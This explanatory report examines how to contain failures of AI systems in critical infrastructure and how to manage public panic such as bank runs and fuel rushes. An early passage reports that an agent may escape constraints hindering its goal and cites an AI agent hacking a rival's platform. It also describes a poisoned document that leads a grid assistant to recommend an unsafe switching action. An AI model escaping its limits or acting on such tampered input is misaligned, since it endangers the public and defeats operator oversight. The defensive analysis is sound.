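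Rate limits slow the spread of an error. If an agent may change the settings at only one substation every ten minutes, it needs more than 33 hours to change 200. If staff notice a bad setting within an hour, it will have reached only about six substations. The operator can also add a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses an automated process when it moves outside set limits, so that the agent stops if two substations raise alarms. Rate limits have a drawback after a storm, when engineers want all 200 substations reset quickly. They may lift the limit and forget to restore it.

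The limits have to be enforced outside the model, since an instruction not to do something is only as reliable as the model that reads it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may escape constraints that hinder its goal, and cites a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent hacked a rival's platform. Giving the agent an account with no permission to open a switch is a stronger barrier than an instruction, unless the agent gains access to one that does.

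Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Thapa and colleagues describe an imagined grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' advice before recommending what to do. An attacker alters one of those documents, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired, rushed operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information. Limiting the AI's authority would not have helped, because it could already only make recommendations.

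An independent check might have prevented the failure. Before anyone carries out the recommendation, a conventional program could calculate the resulting flows and reject any action that would overload a line. This is one form of what CSIRO researchers call a runtime assurance envelope, a set of fixed conditions that the AI's actions must not violate. The envelope protects only against dangers that its designers thought to include.

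### Separate networks and manual operation

Operators can keep the computers that run their equipment off the network that carries email and web traffic. This stops malware from spreading and blocks floods of messages like the one that grounded American flights in November 2026.

The strongest separation is a one-way link, which lets measurements out and nothing back in. An AI system outside can then analyse the plant but cannot send it commands. Engineers cannot repair the plant remotely either, so they have to carry patches in by hand. Researchers think Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, crossed a gap like this on a USB drive. Separation also tends to weaken over time as staff add connections for convenience. An operator that is unsure whether its networks are still separate may shut down anyway, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

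Manual operation helps when the other measures fail. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened switches at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

Regular practice at working by hand is hard to arrange. If a control room has five teams and works by hand for one shift a month, each team practises only two or three times a year. A drill can also cause an outage, so managers tend to choose quiet nights, when the work is least like an emergency. Staff can rehearse a bad storm safely in a simulator, but even with practice they cannot work as fast as software. Operators therefore have to decide in advance which work to drop, as air traffic managers do when they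 limit the number of flights.

### What researchers test and what operators face

The CSIRO review, published in August 2026, sorts the security risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure into five groups:

- new capabilities for attackers and defenders
- tampering with data, models or suppliers before an operator installs the AI
- failures that spread between systems
- loss of effective human control
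- weaknesses in an organisation's ability to respond

Thapa and colleagues then compared the assumptions of AI security research with operators' working conditions. Researchers typically run repeatable experiments offline, on a system with clear boundaries and good data. Operators have to keep a service running without interruption, on old equipment, with a supplier's model they cannot inspect and few chances to test anything. A safeguard that needs frequent retraining or full access to the model may therefore work well in experiments but be useless to a water company.

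False alarms show how much a detector's performance can differ between a laboratory and a plant. A detector that wrongly flags one normal reading in 1,000 would look excellent in a laboratory test where half of the readings come from attacks. In a plant that takes 10,000 readings an hour, it would raise about ten false alarms an hour. If real attacks came once a year, staff would see about 88,000 false alarms for each real one and would soon ignore every alarm.

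The review therefore proposes judging a safeguard by the time from the start of a problem to its containment. If software detects an attack in one second, but staff need ten minutes to confirm it and another twenty to get permission to act, doubling the detector's speed saves only half a second out of half an hour. Letting the shift supervisor disconnect the AI without asking permission would save up to twenty minutes.

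The review offers a useful correction to research that reports only accuracy, but it did not test any safeguard. Of its 226 sources, 157 deal with new capabilities and only 23 with failures that spread between systems. The researchers call the evidence on such spread sparse, and caution that these counts reflect what has been published, not how often events occur. Bounded deployment is sensible engineering, but nobody has yet measured how many failures it prevents.

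### The rules so far

| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI safety components in infrastructure | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their technology suppliers | In application since January 2025 |
| Britain's critical third parties regime | Major suppliers to financial firms | Rules in force since January 2025, but no supplier designated by January 2026 |
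| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | AI in industrial control systems | Voluntary, published in December 2025 |
| NERC and PJM proposals | Large computing loads | Sent to the federal energy regulator in November 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight and resilience to faults. These duties were due to begin for infrastructure on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them by 16 months. The reason given in its preamble is that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

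The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component to cover AI systems whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure poses no danger.

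These duties do not apply to systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although the European Union requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A private power company could therefore avoid the duties for years by keeping an old model, even if a newer one were safer.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. They are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use them as a benchmark. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

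The category is narrow under the draft. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and that the operator's government must have designated it a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same AI system falls outside the category if an undesignated company operates it.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts electricity demand. Its classification of a model that looks for anomalies in grid data depends on how the model is used. The model is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it passes anomalies to a human operator to check, although one model could easily do both in a real control room.

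The most doubtful exclusion is that of a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and electricity traders and affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link to harm. Yet one of the more plausible ways for AI to cause a correlated failure is for many companies to act on the same wrong forecast. The exclusion may also conflict with the July regulation, which covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

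Even if the high-risk duties were read more strictly, they would leave a gap because they apply to one system at a time. Ten power companies could each install the same approved model, since the duties don't limit how many companies may share it.

### Supervising the suppliers

Finance has rules aimed at shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave it. European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical and inspect them. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of AI models.

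Supervisors can fine a critical supplier that refuses to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes to its systems. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. The threat isn't very credible against a cloud company that serves most large banks, because carrying it out quickly would cause the kind of outage that DORA is meant to prevent.

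Britain's regime gives regulators direct powers over a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it. The supplier must then map its supply chain, test its services against severe scenarios and report major incidents. Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, a year after the rules came into force.

Outside finance the rules are patchier. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is sound, but operators don't have to follow it. The agencies advised against letting language models make safety decisions, and said it was better to send data out of the control network than to give an AI system permanent access to it. Thapa and colleagues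 quote the guidance's warnings that AI may react too slowly for some equipment and that its alarms can distract operators.

The EU may also amend NIS2, its main cybersecurity law for essential services. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the proposed amendments were still under negotiation after the AI rules had passed.

In North America, the proposals from NERC and PJM address data centres that disconnect from the grid at the same time, but they need the federal regulator's approval before they become binding. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, cut off large new users in an emergency. That helps when power is short, but not when data centres disconnect on their own, as they did in Virginia. ERCOT has separately proposed that large electronic loads stay connected through brief voltage dips.

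### One provider in several sectors

No regulator in this list monitors an AI provider across every sector it serves. Suppose 30% of the firms in each of banking, electricity, food distribution and transport rely on the same provider's model. The banking supervisor sees that 70% of banks would keep working if the model failed, and the electricity regulator reaches a similar conclusion about power companies. Each may reasonably decide that the dependence is tolerable, although one faulty update could disrupt all four sectors at once.

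Their backup plans may also conflict. If firms in all four sectors name the same second provider as their fallback, that provider may not have room for them all. For example, if two equally large providers each use 70% of their computing capacity and one fails, moving all its customers to the other would raise demand there to 140% of capacity. A regulator who looked only at banks would miss this, because the second provider might have plenty of room for the banks alone.

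The AI Act partly fills the gap. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These do not include an ordinary outage at a model provider that several sectors depend on.

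Responsibility is also hard to assign. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation usually assumes a firm knows and can control the risks it creates. But an AI developer knows the model's weaknesses without knowing how customers will use it, and those customers may not know the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when products from several companies interact, so nobody may know about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the firm that uses the AI, and give developers and intermediaries a share based on what they know and control. Microsoft funded the work, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

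Regulators could start with a shared register of which essential services depend on which models and cloud companies. Thapa and colleagues similarly call for joint exercises and for ways to identify operators affected by the same AI component or update. A complete register would also show attackers which supplier to target. Regulators could reduce that danger by keeping a separate register for each sector and sharing only the names of the largest common suppliers.

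### Would more regulation slow urgent patches?

The strongest practical objection to new rules is that they add delay when operators need to move quickly. Thapa and colleagues observe that attackers can use a new AI capability as soon as it works, while defenders wait for validation and approval. For example, a rule might require every operator to test a security patch for 30 days. If attackers broke into 1% of unpatched organisations each day, they would reach 26% of them before the tests ended. If testing reduced the risk of the patch itself causing a serious outage from one in 200 to one in 1,000, the rule would allow far more harm than it prevented.

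If attacks are rarer, waiting a month to test a patch is slightly better than installing it at once, as long as a break-in does no more damage than an outage. If attackers break into only 0.01% of unpatched organisations a day, the wait lets them into 0.3%, while testing spares 0.4% an outage. A fixed waiting period is a bad rule because the right delay depends on how fast attackers are moving that week.

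Few of the rules described here impose such a wait, and some speed up patching. North American grid standards give utilities 35 days to assess a new security patch for their more important systems, and another 35 to install it or adopt a plan to reduce the risk. Seventy days is too long if attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, but without the deadline some utilities might take longer. The EU's draft guidelines also exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for infrastructure, so the duties for high-risk systems should not delay tools that look for intruders.

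The objection is stronger against the AI Act's treatment of older systems. An operator that is unsure whether an update counts as a significant change in design may delay it to get legal advice. The Commission could prevent this by stating in the final guidelines that security fixes do not count.

Rules can also make fast patching safer by requiring energy and water companies to keep a spare control system. Thapa and colleagues cite evidence that these companies patch slowly partly because they have few opportunities to take systems offline. A company with a spare can patch it first, run it on live data for a few hours, switch over to it, and then patch the original. If the patch is faulty, the original still works. The requirement would be expensive, but it would let a company install an urgent patch the same day without risking the whole service.

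## Containing a loss of confidence

Once a service has failed, the damage depends partly on whether people rush to withdraw cash or buy petrol. Of these rushes, governments have the most experience with bank runs. Their best remedy is deposit insurance, which removes the advantage of withdrawing money before others do.

### Why deposit insurance works

In Diamond's example, depositors who can wait get $181 each if they all wait. They withdraw $128 early only if they fear that others will empty the bank. If the government guarantees the $181, waiting is better even during a run. So they all wait, the bank keeps its investments, and the government pays nothing.

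A partial guarantee can still leave people with a reason to withdraw their money. When savers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007, deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000. If the bank failed, someone with £20,000 could therefore lose £1,800 and wait months for the rest. Regulators said the bank was solvent, but the queues ended only after the government guaranteed its deposits in full.

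Insurance also gives savers less reason to care what a bank does with their money. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations took big risks with insured deposits, and their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Governments can keep a promise about money because central banks can create more of it, but a similar promise about petrol or bread requires stocks, lorries and a fair way to share what there is.

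### Reserves and rationing

Reserves help only if they can reach customers quickly. In the earlier example of a region with a million cars, drivers bought an extra 25 million litres when they all filled their tanks. If a tanker lorry carries 35,000 litres, delivering that fuel takes about 714 extra loads, compared with the 114 the region normally needs each day. Petrol stations could therefore run out even if the region had months of fuel in storage.

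After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the United States set up a petrol reserve in the Northeast of about a million barrels, roughly a third of what East Coast drivers use in a day. The government sold it in 2024. During Britain's run on petrol in 2021, there was plenty of fuel but too few tanker drivers to deliver it. The government sent soldiers to drive tankers, but they didn't start until 4 October, more than a week after the worst day. Reserves are more useful in a long shortage, which Sweden is preparing for. It said in 2026 that it would begin building reserves of food, fuel and power, according to Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026).

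Purchase limits often fail because they are too high. In 2021 the British petrol retailer EG Group limited customers to £30 of fuel, enough for about 22 litres. A half-full 50-litre tank has room for only 25, so the limit hardly restrained drivers who were topping up.

A minimum purchase could work better. If stations sold at least 40 litres at a time, only drivers with less than a fifth of a tank could buy. In the region with a million cars, about 200,000 drivers would qualify on the first day and buy 9 million litres, less than the 12 million in the stations' tanks. The rule would be hard on motorcyclists and on people who can't afford 40 litres at once. Several American states set minimum purchases during the shortage of 1979, but they also restricted the days on which people could buy, so it is hard to tell how much the minimums helped.

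Rationing comes closest to deposit insurance when it guarantees everyone a share. In February 2020 Taiwan took control of its supply of face masks and let each adult buy two a week at a fixed price, using identity numbers to prevent repeat purchases. People still queued, but those who arrived first could not buy other people's share. Taiwan could do this because it had a national register and was rapidly expanding production. A supermarket that limits each customer to two packets of pasta cannot guarantee that any will be left for people at the back of the queue.

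### Paying without a network

A card payment normally needs the bank's approval, but the chip and the shop's terminal can approve a small purchase offline and send the details later. The customer may turn out not to have the money. If 2% of 1,000 offline payments of £50 later fail, someone must bear a £1,000 loss, which may be less than the profit a supermarket would lose by closing. Sweden's central bank set a target that by 1 July 2026 people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a data outage of up to a week. Offline payment still needs a working terminal, so it helps more in a network failure than in a long blackout.

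Cash worked well as a fallback on 1 June 2018, when a faulty switch in one of Visa's data centres caused 5.2 million card payments to fail across Europe. Cash machines still worked, so shoppers could withdraw money. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, the machines had no power, so only people who already had cash could pay with it.

Several authorities advise people to keep some cash at home. The Dutch central bank suggests €70 per adult and €30 per child, and Sweden's figure is about 1,000 kronor ($105), according to Semafor. If all of Britain's roughly 55 million adults withdrew £70 on the same day, each of the country's 45,000 or so cash machines would have to dispense about £85,000, and many would run out. Spread over a year, the same withdrawals would average about £235 a day per machine.

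### Pauses that start a rush

Exchanges pause trading to give investors time to think, but the prospect of a pause can make investors sell sooner if they fear being unable to sell later. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. Anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell before the second. On the rule's first day, the index's fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Three days later, the market was open for only about 15 minutes, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

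American exchanges had more success in March 2020. They also paused trading for 15 minutes, but only after a 7% fall, and the next threshold was 13%. The market hit the first threshold on four days that month and never reached the second. An industry study found no significant sign that the prospect of a pause had led traders to sell. The wider gap between thresholds probably helped, though the Federal Reserve was also supporting markets.

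Closing banks works on the same principle, and a pause does more good if people learn something reassuring before it ends. President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week in March 1933, while officials checked which were sound and Congress passed a law that in effect promised to support them. Within two weeks of the reopening, Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded, according to the economist William Silber. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 without a similar promise, and kept some restrictions on moving money until 2019.

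### Household stocks and the timing problem

A household that already has food and water doesn't need to join a rush to buy them. In November 2024 Sweden began posting a brochure on preparing for crisis or war to more than five million homes, advising people to be able to manage for a week. In March 2025 the European Commission urged EU residents to keep supplies for at least 72 hours.

Britain followed on 22 October 2026 with a three-year campaign called "Be Ready". The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) recommends preparing for three days of disruption, because people who can look after themselves leave emergency services free to help those who can't. The checklist includes cash and a battery or wind-up radio, according to Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026).

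Most households still had a lot of emergency supplies to buy. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that 60% of the 10,791 adults questioned that spring had three days' food that needed no cooking. While 37% said they had three days' bottled water, only 4% reported having enough when asked how many litres they had.

Whether shops run out depends on how quickly people fill such a gap. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, each person has two of the nine litres of water they need. Together they lack 700,000 litres, or 64 days' sales if the town's shops normally sell 11,000 litres a day. Buying this water over the campaign's three years would add about 6% to sales. But if a fifth of the residents tried to buy their share in one weekend, the shops would need 162,000 litres, including normal sales. Shops with a week's stock,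 77,000 litres, would run out.

If two thirds of the town has already stocked up on water when a scare comes, and the same proportion of the others rushes to the shops, that weekend's sales come to about 69,000 litres and the shops don't run out. Stocking up early therefore also protects people who haven't done so. Storing tap water in clean bottles would be better still, because it costs almost nothing and doesn't reduce the shops' stock.

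The same advice can start a run if officials give it during a scare. In March 2012, when British tanker drivers were threatening to strike, a Cabinet Office minister, Francis Maude, suggested keeping extra petrol in a jerry can. Petrol sales soon more than doubled and some stations ran dry, although the drivers never went on strike. In February 2003 American officials recommended duct tape and plastic sheeting just after raising the terrorism alert level, and shops sold out. Within days the homeland security secretary told people not to seal their homes.

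"Be Ready" was somewhere in between. Semafor reported that ministers were preparing it in August, but it began in the same week that organisations were shutting down websites because of the flaws in PHP. Ingham (2026), in *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch*, also cites figures from the research firm Worldpanel showing that sales of hand sanitiser rose 83% and tinned and jarred goods 37% in the first ten days.

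Worldpanel said "this wasn't panic buying", because more people were buying the recommended items and few were buying large amounts. About 400,000 more people a day bought tinned meat, but the typical purchase stayed at 500 grams. This is weak evidence of calm, since the same pattern emptied shelves in March 2020. The size of the increase is more reassuring, because ten days of sales 67% above normal add up to less than one extra week of normal sales, about a tenth of what the imaginary town lacked.

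Reports from shops were mixed. Carey's *Beans, water and radios sell out after UK's stockpile warning* (2026) described shortages within days. EconoTimes' *UK Retailers Report Mixed Sales After Three-Day Preparedness Advice* (2026) reported that the supermarket chain Iceland sold 40% more tinned goods over the first weekend, but that several large chains saw no material change. EconoTimes' *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign* (2026) cited figures from Focal Systems, which monitors supermarket shelves, showing that by 28 October shelf gaps had tripled for long-life milk and nearly doubled for bottled water, though storms may have contributed. Gaps for tinned food were about normal for the season.

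The effect on total spending was small. *Retail sales, Great Britain* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) shows that sales volumes rose 0.7% in October, after falling 0.6% in September, and that supermarkets reported selling more tinned goods and long-life milk. None of these figures can separate the campaign's effect from that of the PHP alarm.

The campaign's advice to build up supplies during ordinary shopping trips is sensible, but 29% of people in the survey said a lack of money kept them from preparing further. Richer households increased their buying most in 2020, so they can help people who can't afford to prepare by stocking up early themselves.

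### What officials should say

Officials often delay a statement because they don't yet know the cause of a failure, but they could say that they don't know. A team at Cambridge led by Anne Marthe van der Bles tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Adding a range to a number reduced trust in it only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings that the number might be wrong reduced trust more. The experiments used figures such as unemployment, not emergencies, but they suggest that people can accept a statement like "power will return in four to eight hours".

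Without official information, people have to guess what is happening. EIS Council's *Misinformation is now a crisis response threat* warns that false stories spread when official information is late or unclear, and can trigger panic buying. After Hurricane Beryl cut power to over two million customers around Houston in July 2024, the electricity company's outage map was out of service, so residents worked out which areas had power from a burger chain's app that showed which restaurants were open.

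Research on disaster warnings, much of it by the American sociologist Dennis Mileti and the geographer John Sorensen, found that people rarely act on the first warning they hear. They check it with friends, neighbours and other media. One named official should therefore decide what the message is, but people need to hear it from many places. The message should also tell them exactly what to do. For example, "Deliveries are normal, so if your tank is more than a quarter full, please wait until Thursday" is more useful than "Don't panic buy", provided that it is true, because drivers can use it to decide whether to wait.

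False reassurance is harmful because officials may need people to believe them again the next day. If a minister says shops have plenty of bread and customers then find empty shelves, those customers have less reason to believe a later promise that bread will arrive on Friday. It would be safer for the minister to admit that some shops have run out and say when the next deliveries are due.

False alarms also do harm, though researchers disagree about how much. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A later survey in the south-eastern states found little sign that false alarms made people complacent. Correcting an error quickly seems wise either way. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to residents' phones saying that a missile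 was coming. It took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because the agency had no message ready for a false alarm.

### Proving that a message is official

A convincing fake could undo this work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) describes AI-generated pictures of mutated sea life that people shared as proof of harm from radiation. It notes that volunteers' corrections on social media can reduce the spread of such claims, but often come too late in an emergency.

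Officials probably can't detect every fake, so they do better to make genuine messages easy to check. Truby wants governments to register trusted senders and prepare message templates in advance. Singapore requires organisations that send texts under a name to register that name, and phones label texts from unregistered names as likely scams. Since 2024 the country's government agencies have sent most of their texts under a single name. These measures make it harder to fake an official text, but they don't stop someone from posting a false video of a minister.

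Official alert channels can have weaknesses too. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado showed that someone with cheap radio equipment could send fake presidential alerts to nearby phones, and estimated that four small transmitters could reach most of a 50,000-seat stadium. The phones they tested had no way to check who had sent an alert. Digital signatures would let phones check this, but phone makers and network operators worldwide would have to agree on how to use them.

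Truby also recommends sending authenticated messages by analogue methods such as radio, which would still work if the internet failed. In the Cabinet Office survey, only 23% of people had a battery, solar or wind-up FM radio, not counting those in cars and phones, while 74% knew about the government's phone alerts, up from 63% a year earlier. Phone alerts depend on masts whose batteries may last less than an hour, so a country needs both radio and phone alerts.

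### Plans for an AI emergency

Governments have begun to plan for emergencies involving AI, but most of the arrangements cover reporting or cybersecurity rather than public confidence.

| Arrangement | Status | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| China's national emergency plan | Has listed AI security incidents since February 2025 | None widely reported |
| American playbook for sharing information on AI cyber incidents | Voluntary, published in January 2025 | Two in 2024, while officials were drafting it |
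| Incident reporting in California, New York and the EU | Required by law | Not a response plan |
| Australia's crisis framework | Covers AI incidents without a dedicated plan | Campaigners have proposed some |
| Truby's international plan under the United Nations | Proposal | None |

China's emergency plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A Chinese national standards committee also issued a response guide for generative AI in September 2025. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They want Australia to write one because its cyber plan covers only harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data, which leaves out cases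 such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

This argument is weaker for failures of essential services. If a model that schedules food deliveries goes down, the cyber plan already applies. But Grundy and Sadler are still right that AI developers and data-centre operators don't know Australia's emergency managers and shouldn't meet them for the first time during a crisis. Grundy and Sadler also want officials to agree in advance who may restrict a model or roll it back, and what would happen to services that rely on it.

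Somebody also has to declare the emergency. Truby proposes a shared severity scale and a global coordinator within the United Nations, partly modelled on the World Health Organization's power to declare a health emergency. That process can be slow. In January 2020 the organisation's advisers were divided over COVID-19, and it declared an emergency a week after they first met. Panic buying can empty a city's petrol stations in half that time, so national officials would have to act first. Chatham House, a British research institute, observes that governments can decide quickly when others accept their authority, but responses stall when others don't.

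A declaration could start a run, because everyone would hear it and know that others had heard it. Officials can reduce this risk by separating what the public needs to know from what operators need to know. The public needs to know which service has failed, what to do, and when it should return. Operators have a much greater need to know whether AI caused the failure, because they have to decide what to switch off.

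Operators need that information within hours. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give AI providers 24 hours to notify the government after discovering an incident. Officials could then coordinate containment, investigate, and require every relevant provider to improve its safeguards. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, about as long as Silicon Valley Bank took to collapse. California generally allows 15 days, and its law covers catastrophic risks rather than ordinary outages. The Future Society's *AI security policy* distinguishes reporting from responding, and notes that the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system becomes dangerously capable.

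A government hotline can help only if operators notice they share a problem. An electricity company that gets strange forecasts can't easily tell whether the fault is in the model or in its own data. It could keep 100 test cases with known correct answers and rerun them. If the model fails many that it used to pass, it has probably changed. If it passes, the company should check its own data first, though a rare flaw could escape the tests. If a food distributor using the same model sees the same tests fail, both can switch to their fallbacks without waiting for the provider to admit a fault.

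Governments need similar contacts with one another. Truby recommends that every country name a contact point that is available day and night, as police forces already do for cybercrime. Technical experts may be more useful than diplomats in the first hours. Chatham House found that direct contacts between experts helped the response to WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals and organisations around the world in 2017, because the experts could work outside normal diplomacy.

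The few exercises so far have mostly tested officials and companies. The American government has run two, in which agencies and AI developers practised sharing information about attacks on AI systems. *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, published by the Center for AI Policy in 2025, describes another, in which public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts considered how AI could disrupt emergency services. An exercise on public confidence would have to include supermarkets, fuel distributors and banks, and present them with a scenario in which card payments are failing, a fake video of the prime minister is spreading, and nobody knows whether an AI model is at fault. The participants would then have an hour to agree on what to tell people who are deciding whether to fill their cars.
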